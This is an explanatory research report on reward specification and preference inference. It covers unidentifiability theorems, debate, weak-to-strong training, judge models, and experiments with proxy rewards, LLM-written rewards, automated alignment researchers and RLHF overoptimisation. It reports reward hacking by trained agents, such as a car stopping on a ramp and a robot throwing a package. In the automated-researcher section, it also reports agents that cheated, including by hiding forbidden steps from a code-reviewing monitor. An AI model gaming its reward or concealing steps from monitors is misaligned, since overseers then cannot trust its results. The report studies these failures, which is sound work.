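Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong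 assume that it already knows the whole policy and environment, so it can predict everything the person will do.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

For example, suppose Ana can have cake or fruit after lunch and always chooses cake. The table gives three explanations for her choice, which follow a construction in the paper.

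| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How Ana chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Cake |
| Perversity | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less | Fruit |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever she values | Either |

All three predict the same lunches, and so does the more familiar explanation that Ana would rather eat fruit but cannot resist cake. Watching her for longer or moving the cake to the far end of the room would not show which explanation is right, because whatever she does across all such situations, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour.

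The problem remains when choices are partly random. Let *d* be how much more Ana values cake than fruit, and let β measure how reliably she acts on her values. A common model gives the probability that she takes the cake as

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}.$$

If she takes it three times in four, then β*d* = ln 3, or about 1.1. This fits a clear preference and moderate reliability (*d* = 1.1, β = 1), a slight preference and high reliability (*d* = 0.11, β = 10), or a preference for fruit and a tendency to choose what she likes less (*d* = −1.1, β = −1). The data determine the product but not β or *d* separately (own example). A method that fixes β at 1 will give a definite value for *d*, but that value depends partly on the assumption.

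Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In Ana's case, a helper that always serves cake loses 1 if she is perverse, and one that always serves fruit loses 1 if she is competent. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 1/2 in either case.

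The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this favours the crude explanations over an account of Ana's real tastes and lapses. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation must generate Ana's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the program for the policy alone. The habit explanation adds only a little to that program, and the explanations by competence and perversity are nearly as short. An account of her real tastes and lapses would have to contain more. A preference for short programs also cannot separate any explanation from its mirror image, because reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner takes hardly any extra code.

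This argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language that expresses the realistic explanation in a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong limit their formal result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild restriction.

Scientists often meet theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the relative probability of two such theories never changes, and that this does not matter in practice because either will do for making predictions. But a helper has to act on its account of what Ana wants, and two accounts that predict the same lunch choices can call for different desserts.

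### Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

An observer needs assumptions about people's wants or their rationality that observation cannot provide, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must share such assumptions.

Some researchers reply that language models have largely solved the problem in practice, because human writing is full of diets that people break, promises that they regret and explanations of why somebody did something foolish. A model trained on it can read that Ana joined a slimming club, hid a cake wrapper and apologised to her doctor, and conclude that she probably wants to eat less cake. The theorem still holds, but it applies to an observer with no assumptions, whereas a language model has learned assumptions about people from its training text.

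This reply is strong for ordinary cases. It shows that designers don't have to list the assumptions themselves, but not that the assumptions are right. Everything Ana writes about what she wants is also behaviour, and we can choose a planner that explains it away, just as we can for the cake. The model treats her apology as evidence because people usually do. When people disagree about a case, such as whether a gambler who keeps returning to the casino really wants to stop, the text contains both views, and choosing between them requires something other than the text.

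Another objection is that a model may use the phrase "human flourishing" just as people do in every situation they have written about, yet this doesn't settle what the phrase covers in situations nobody has imagined. An agent that maximises a score based on the phrase has an incentive to look for such situations, because an odd case that technically fits may be easier to produce than real flourishing. Defenders of the reply answer that a language model has no incentive to distort the meanings of words if it only interprets the goal and a separate system pursues it. But the separate system could still learn to produce results that mislead the interpreter, as the simulated hand did by hovering in front of the camera.

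### What delegation can add to a message

Suppose designers write a short description of what they want and have a model turn it into a full objective. Marklund and colleagues' limit on a proxy's information treats everything the model draws on as a single message. Separating the designers' message from the model's training text makes it easier to see what the model contributes. The argument below is this report's own inference from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

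Let *r\** be the intended reward function, *M* the designers' message and *T* the text that the model learned from. The model produces a proxy *r̂* from *M* and *T*, perhaps with some random choices that are unrelated to *r\**. Processing cannot create information about *r\**, so

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\le\; I(r^*; M, T) \;=\; I(r^*; M) + I(r^*; T \mid M).$$

The quantity *I*(*r\**; *M*) is the information the message contains about the intended reward, and *I*(*r\**; *T* | *M*) is the further information the text provides about it. The model can add no more than *I*(*r\**; *T* | *M*), however capable it is.

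For example, suppose the intended objective is one of 1,024 equally likely standards. Identifying it takes 10 bits. A message worth 4 bits leaves 64 candidates. If the text shows how people usually judge such cases and eliminates all but 4 of these, it adds another 4 bits. The last 2 bits are in neither the message nor the text, so even a perfect reasoner would pick the right standard only one time in four. A larger model may extract more of what the text contains, but it would need another source for the last 2 bits, such as an answer from the designers or a new observation of how people live.

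The text may include standards that these designers do not share. The factory owners of 1820 could have trained their planning system on everything then in print, which included both condemnations and defences of child labour. For the system to adopt the critics' standard, its instructions, its training or the balance of the text would have to favour that standard, and the owners would hardly have asked for this.

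A reward function can also mislead a robot when the person who wrote it is mistaken about the environment. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches writes a reward that favours the wrong one. They conclude that no reward function would both look right to this supervisor and make the robot end up safe. They suggest that the robot should work out which states the supervisor hopes to reach or avoid, because those hopes remain valid even when the supervisor is wrong about the switches.

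The example requires that the robot cannot act after pressing a switch, so the supervisor can reward only the press. If the supervisor could reward the safe end state directly, the confusion would do no harm, because a robot that understood the switches would press the correct one.

### Information and computation

The inequality limits information, and information theory does not measure how hard something is to calculate. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position. The best moves therefore add no information to the rules, even though nobody can work them out for most positions. Similarly, an objective can contain nothing beyond the designers' own standard and still rank results in ways they could not have worked out. This last point is also the report's own inference.

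For example, designers might adopt the principle that a tax system should never take a larger share of income from a poorer household than from a richer one. A model that applied this one-sentence principle to a ten-thousand-page tax code might find that a particular mix of housing credit, childcare allowance and part-time work violates the principle. The designers did not know this, but their principle and the code already implied it. An objective built this way would exceed its designers' judgement without adding new values.

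Computation can even help with questions about values. Suppose the factory owners believed that nobody should face a serious danger without being able to understand it, and that young children could not understand the dangers of a mill. A model could deduce from these beliefs that young children should not face serious dangers in a mill, a conclusion the owners had never accepted. But the owners could then give up either the practice of exposing young children to those dangers or one of the beliefs, and the beliefs alone do not determine which. To choose for them, a model would need more information about what they would stand by after reflection, so the limit on information would apply again.

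The designers also have to decide whether to trust the calculation. They can check the tax example by working through a single household, but many consequences of a standard cannot be checked so quickly.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to win debates in which they argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who could not find the truth alone could still recognise which side had withstood the other's criticism.

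They support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves in some board game. A complete proof must cover every possible reply. If Black has 30 replies at each move, that is about 10⁵⁹ lines of play (own arithmetic). In a debate, the model that claims a win plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins within 40 moves exactly when the claim is true.

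More generally, they consider a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A single adviser can convince such a judge of the answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. Two perfect debaters can extend this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

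An honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this problem for questions that a long but feasible procedure could settle. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. To see how this could work, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. They compare their results at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the dispute lies in the first half, and otherwise it lies in the second. After 20 halvings they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

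Many arguments do not have such a clear sequence of steps. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater offers a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a newer protocol that lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. This result holds only under a stability assumption, which roughly requires that small errors in judging the parts of an argument do not change the conclusion.

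All these guarantees assume the judge gets the small final questions right. Debate can therefore give a judge access to a lot of computation, but it does not correct the standard the judge applies. A factory owner judging a debate about children's working hours would check each step against his own view of what children may properly do. Experiments are needed to show whether actual models and people behave like the debaters and judges in the theorems.

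### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another possibility is to train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor and hope that it does not copy all the mistakes. Researchers call the hoped-for improvement weak-to-strong generalisation. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple relation for models that predict a number and measure error by the average squared difference:

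$$\text{error of strong model} \;\le\; \text{error of supervisor} \;-\; \text{misfit}.$$

The misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions after training and the supervisor's labels. The larger the misfit, the larger the guaranteed improvement.

A small example shows how this works (own example). Two answers say the same thing in different words, and both deserve a score of 5. A weak supervisor gives them 4 and 8, for an average squared error of 5. The strong model represents the two answers as equivalent, so it must give them the same score, and the score that best fits the labels is 6. Its misfit is 4 and its error is 1, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The model removed the error caused by the supervisor's inconsistency because it could not reproduce that inconsistency.

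The remaining error of 1 comes from the supervisor's tendency to score this content too highly. If the supervisor had given both answers 8, the strong model would have copied the labels exactly, so the misfit would be 0 and there would be no improvement. Such training can therefore remove errors that do not fit the strong model's representation of the task, but not errors that fit it closely, which may well include a supervisor's consistent moral blind spot.

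The theorem also assumes that the strong model could represent the correct scores, and that it can learn the average of any two scoring rules it can learn. The first assumption matters more here because it means that the missing information is already in the strong model, presumably from its earlier training, and the supervisor's labels only help to bring it out. This agrees with the information argument, since the strong model can exceed its supervisor by drawing on another source.

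### How much labelling a judge model can save

Developers would like judge models to replace most human labels, with a small sample of human labels kept to correct for the judge's biases. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting for bias can more than halve the number of human labels needed to measure the model's performance.

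To see why, suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on those answers agree with human labels 90 percent of the time. A program that approved every answer would agree equally often and provide no information. A judge with this rate of agreement is most useful when its only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. Even then, a measurement that would otherwise take 1,000 human labels takes about 556 (own calculation, assuming the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited).

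The theorem is about measuring average performance, so it does not directly limit using a judge model as a reward in training. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates can save more than half of the labels. But developers evaluating a model that outperforms every available judge will still need people, or another trustworthy source, for at least half of the labels they would have needed without a judge.

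## Experiments with rewards written by people and by language models

Most experiments on written rewards are practical versions of the reward design problem, in which researchers compare reward functions by a fixed selection criterion. These experiments can show whose rewards lead to better scores, but not whether a model could have written a better criterion, so it matters who supplied the criterion.

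### Proxies written by hand

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when people write the proxy and agents get better at maximising it. They used four simulated environments:

- In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers, at a motorway merge or a bottleneck.
- In the epidemic environment, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
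- In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

For each environment, they wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended objective and at least one flawed proxy, making nine proxies in total. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced a consideration with a similar one, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One measured speed only near the merge.

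The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases the fall was sudden, because beyond a certain size the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest example is the merge, where the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to let the car join the motorway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. If 19 cars are on the motorway and the ramp car merges, all 20 might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops instead, the other 19 might travel at 22, which raises the average over all 20 to 20.9 even though the stopped car never arrives (own example). Nothing in the small networks' behaviour pointed to this, so Pan and colleagues warn against relying on visible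 trends to predict reward hacking.

Their other measures of capability gave broadly similar results. In the traffic environment, letting the agent control acceleration more precisely left the proxy return about the same and lowered the true return. In Riverraid, when the penalty for jerky flying was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although enlarging the network had not lowered it.

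This also happened with proxies that were not obviously bad. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in agents that were hacking the proxy. The exception was the speed proxy at the merge, where the correlation was negative. Very high correlations did seem to protect against hacking.

More capable agents do not always do worse on the true reward when trained on an imperfect proxy. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they scored well on both rewards. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

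Pan and colleagues chose the true rewards themselves, and two of the five failures depend heavily on that choice. The other three, all in traffic, are harder to excuse. In the glucose environment, the proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units (own arithmetic), and the extra insulin cost more than the reduction in risk saved. A patient with good insurance would consider the same treatment an improvement. In the epidemic environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political cost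 of imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them. A health minister might well prefer the larger network's plan.

In practice, designers may rarely or never observe the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a policy people had already approved. They tested several detectors, and each performed near or below chance on at least one task.

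### Eureka

A designer who can score finished behaviour can let a language model write the proxies. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated robots with a system called Eureka. It searches for a reward much as Singh and colleagues' simulations did, except that GPT-4 writes the candidates:

1. The researchers give GPT-4 a short description of the task and the environment's source code, which shows what a reward function can refer to, such as joint angles and speeds.
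2. GPT-4 writes a batch of 16 reward functions in Python.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a new agent on each one.
4. A fitness function, written by people, scores each trained agent, for example by its running speed or how often it succeeds.
5. The program keeps the reward function whose agent scored highest and converts its training record into text. This includes the fitness score and the value of each term in the reward at intervals during training.
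6. GPT-4 reads the text and writes the next batch. If one term hardly changed during training, for example, the agent was probably not learning from it, so GPT-4 may rescale or replace it.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function it has found. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 83 percent of the tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts.

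They also compared the values that the two kinds of reward assigned. Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the experts', and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, yet Eureka's reward led to better results. This suggests that GPT-4 found ways of teaching the task that the experts had not used, rather than simply reproducing rewards it had seen in training. But people had written the measure used to judge these rewards as better.

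The comparison also favours Eureka because it tried 80 candidates in each run and kept the one that scored best on the fitness function, while the experts had a single published reward for each task. Experts might also have done better with 80 attempts and the same feedback.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but cannot define good performance for itself. Two other systems from the same period relied on people in different ways. In Language to Rewards, the person giving the instruction decides what the robot should do. The system turns their description of a motion into reward code, which a separate controller uses to choose the robot's actions. Text2Reward also writes code from a description and the environment's source code, but people comment on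 the results and the model revises the code, so the selection criterion is partly their judgement.

### Searching more widely

Later systems improved on Eureka's search. Eureka builds each round on its best candidate so far, so it may abandon an idea that would have worked after two or three more changes. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. The program chooses which branch to extend by weighing how well each has scored and how little it has been explored. The language model then changes the terms or weights of a reward, combines it with successful rewards from elsewhere in the tree, reviews the branch's history, or tries something deliberately different.

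On hard tasks, nearly all the early candidates score close to zero, so their scores do little to guide the search. RF-Agent therefore also has the model estimate how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level agent. This estimate influences which branch the program extends, but its weight declines as the search continues. The search aims for the highest score on the benchmark's own measure, such as forward speed or success rate, which the people who built the benchmark chose.

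Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks and report an average score for seven of them. A score of 0 matches the result of training directly on the benchmark's measure, and a score of 1 matches the result of training on the human-written reward. The middle column of the table gives their results with GPT-4o, and the last column gives the averages without the cabinet-opening task (own calculation from the paper's scores).

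| Source of the reward | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1 | 1 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve, an evolutionary search | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent scores highest in both columns, but the cabinet task accounts for most of its apparent advantage over people. The human-written reward for that task was barely better than training on the measure directly (0.11 against 0.04), so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes a normalised score of almost 11. On the other six tasks, its average advantage over the human rewards is about a third. Eureka's rewards did worse than the human ones at making a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid run fast.

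The results also depended on the language model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's and Revolve's scores on the seven tasks fell to 0.63 and 0.67, below the human-written rewards, while RF-Agent still scored 1.70. The other ten tasks involve two robot hands, and Gao and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini for these, with up to 512 candidates per search. On several tasks where the human-written rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks, Eureka and Revolve achieved less than half the success rate of those rewards, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. All three systems did well on tasks where the human-written rewards were weak.

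### Watching what the robot does

A better search makes it more important that the score captures what people want. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Eureka often completed a task in a way that violated the task's instructions. In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only where the package ended up.

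Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds feedback from video. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, and the program trains an agent on each. GPT-5 then looks at recordings of the trained agents, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains its scores. The reward function with the highest average score goes into the next round, where GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code.

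In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed it to the target. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5. It then rewrote the reward so that moving the box forward counted only in proportion to the contact made by the hand with weaker contact, which meant that pushing with the chest alone would earn nothing for progress.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 16 tasks. They gave Eureka the same language model and computing budget as RDA. They measured success with the benchmarks' checks. For alignment, meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction, GPT-4.1 rated videos on a five-point scale, and they converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1.

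RDA and Eureka performed similarly on 12 tabletop tasks. RDA scored 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, and Eureka scored 0.87 for both. The detailed human-written rewards scored 0.68 and 0.74. On the four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for alignment and Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The human-written rewards scored 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success.

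In the package task, RDA's robot was delivering the package every time within the first two rounds, when its alignment score was only 0.30. Judging by success alone, there would have been no reason to continue the search, but the alignment score had risen to 0.68 by the end.

In RDA, people supply the instruction and GPT-5 applies it. GPT-5's scores select the rewards, and GPT-4.1 then rates the results on much the same question, so the alignment comparison favours RDA over a system that was not given the videos. Both models come from the same company and may miss the same errors. Still, the difference between pushing a package and throwing it is easy to see, and RDA's selection measure was clearly closer to the instruction than the benchmark's check was. The improvement came from using more of what people had written, since the instruction already required continuous contact.

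### When the model writes the measure too

In Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, the language model also writes the measures used to compare candidate rewards. The user provides only a description of the robot and a one-sentence goal, such as "Open the cabinet door".

Like Eureka, the system writes and tests reward functions in rounds, but it replaces the human-written fitness function with three "analysers". To create each analyser, a language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a numerical measure, and writes code to calculate it and rank the candidates by it. Each analyser votes for its preferred candidate, and the majority wins. This is meant to let two analysers outvote a third whose measure is poor.

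Cardenoso and Caarls wrote their own measures to test whether this worked. These were the average squared angle of a pole balanced on a cart, a quadcopter's distance from its target, the forward speed of the ant and the humanoid, and the share of time that the cabinet drawer was open at least 0.35 units. Eureka, which they ran for comparison, had used the same measures to guide its search.

They ran each system ten times per task, then trained agents on the resulting rewards with four new random seeds. The table gives the average scores on the human-written measures. "Original" is the reward that came with the simulator, and "given measures" is a version of LEARN-Opt that used the human-written measures in its search.

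| Task | Better if | Original | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Given measures, average run | Eureka, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole (thousandths) | Lower | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 | 4.52 |
| Quadcopter | Lower | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Ant | Higher | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid | Higher | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet | Higher | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

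LEARN-Opt's best run beat the original reward on four of the five tasks and beat Eureka's best run on three, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. LEARN-Opt's average run was worse than the original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls accept that a user would need several runs to find a good reward.

This weakens the claim that the system needs no human measure. In the reported results, the best of the ten runs was the one that scored best on the human-written measures. A user without such measures would have ten reward functions and no independent way to choose between them. The analysers could perhaps also compare the winners of the ten runs, but the reported best scores do not show how well they would do this.

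The human measures also helped during the search. When LEARN-Opt used them in place of its own, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the runs varied much less. The quadcopter also improved considerably. The effect was small for the humanoid and the cabinet, and results for the pole got worse.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested the analysers directly on 150 sets of results. They counted a panel of analysers as correct when it chose the same candidate as the human-written measure. They used the panels' accuracy to decide how many analysers and measures the system should have, and three analysers with one measure each seemed a good compromise.

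Tests like this one cannot show that a model has written a better measure than the human one, because they count every disagreement with the human measure as an error. Suppose the analysers noticed that the fastest ant was damaging its joints and chose a slightly slower one that ran smoothly. The researchers might agree, on reflection, that this was the better choice, but the test would still record an error because the human measure counts only speed. To show that the model's measure was better, researchers would have to examine the disagreements and decide which measure was right, for reasons independent of both.

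The tasks also made the measures fairly easy to derive. The ant's goal is to "run forward as fast as possible", so the measure is forward speed. The cabinet task is less specific, because its description doesn't define how far a drawer must move to count as open. None of the five tasks requires a model to work out what people value when they haven't said it or don't agree.

### Automated alignment researchers

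In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) apply the same division of labour to language models. In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had AI agents design the training, including its data and objective. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

They chose ten alignment failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). For each failure, the researchers selected three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

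$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

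Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another model checked the code for prohibited shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The method then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the test questions.

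The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the failures in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as an additional check. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, so it mattered that people had provided a broad criterion.

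For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

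Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, and since each score contains some random error, the best one is probably an overestimate. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Several rounds of feedback might have fixed some of these.

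In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents did not seem to need a person to tell them where to start on a fixed set of benchmarks. However, both groups had access to the same published human research.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. They regard this kind of work as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. But fallible humans choose and build the benchmarks, and language models grade the answers on some of them. If every benchmark for deception shared a mistaken idea of what counts as deceptive, the search would favour methods that fit the mistake, and a hidden benchmark based on the same idea would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues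 propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

In an early trial on a much larger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed further training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. The researchers caution that this is only weak evidence about alignment more generally, since they trained for and measured only those ten.

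Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded 2.4 percent, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to resemble the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitoring detected.

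## Experiments in which a trained model acts as the judge

Eureka could search for rewards because people had written a program that scored each finished run. When nobody can write such a program, a reward model or a judge model can do the scoring. This saves people a lot of time, but the agent learns to produce whatever the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

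Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, carried out the backflip experiment that Rudner and Toner mention, using a simulated one-legged robot. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The robot practised, and a standard learning algorithm trained it to maximise the reward that a neural network predicted.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the practice, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
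3. The network, which was the reward model, adjusted its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward, and the clip's score is the total. If clips A and B have totals *R*_A and *R*_B, the model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work in much the same way. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

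For example, suppose people prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four. The best fit scores A above B, and B above C, by ln 3 (about 1.1) each. The model then predicts that people would prefer A to C nine times in ten, although nobody has compared them (own example). Adding 5 to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

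This is the formula that described Ana's choice of cake, with her reliability fixed at 1. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, but this does not correct for mistakes that people make consistently.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so they were judging by their own idea of a good backflip.

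They also tested the method on ordinary robot tasks, hiding the existing reward from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Like the novelty bonus for Singh and colleagues' bird, it improved performance on a measure that stayed the same.

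The comparisons had to continue as the agent improved. When they all came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how hard one can optimise against a reward model before results get worse. Human judging would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

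They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and wrote *d* for its square root. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

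The starting model scores zero. The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they fade.

For example, in best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is *d*(1 − 0.1*d*). Its slope, 1 − 0.2*d*, is positive until *d* reaches 5, where the score peaks at 2.5. The score is back to zero at *d* = 10, and at *d* = 12 it is −2.4, worse than before any optimisation. The proxy score rises the whole time, so designers who see only the proxy would have no reason to stop optimising.

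Best-of-*n* sampling approaches the peak very slowly, because its divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With these constants, 1,000 samples give a *d* of about 2.4 and a gold score of 1.84. 60,000 samples raise the score to only 2.16, and reaching the peak would take about 200 billion samples (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can move it much further from its starting point. Its curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

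The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

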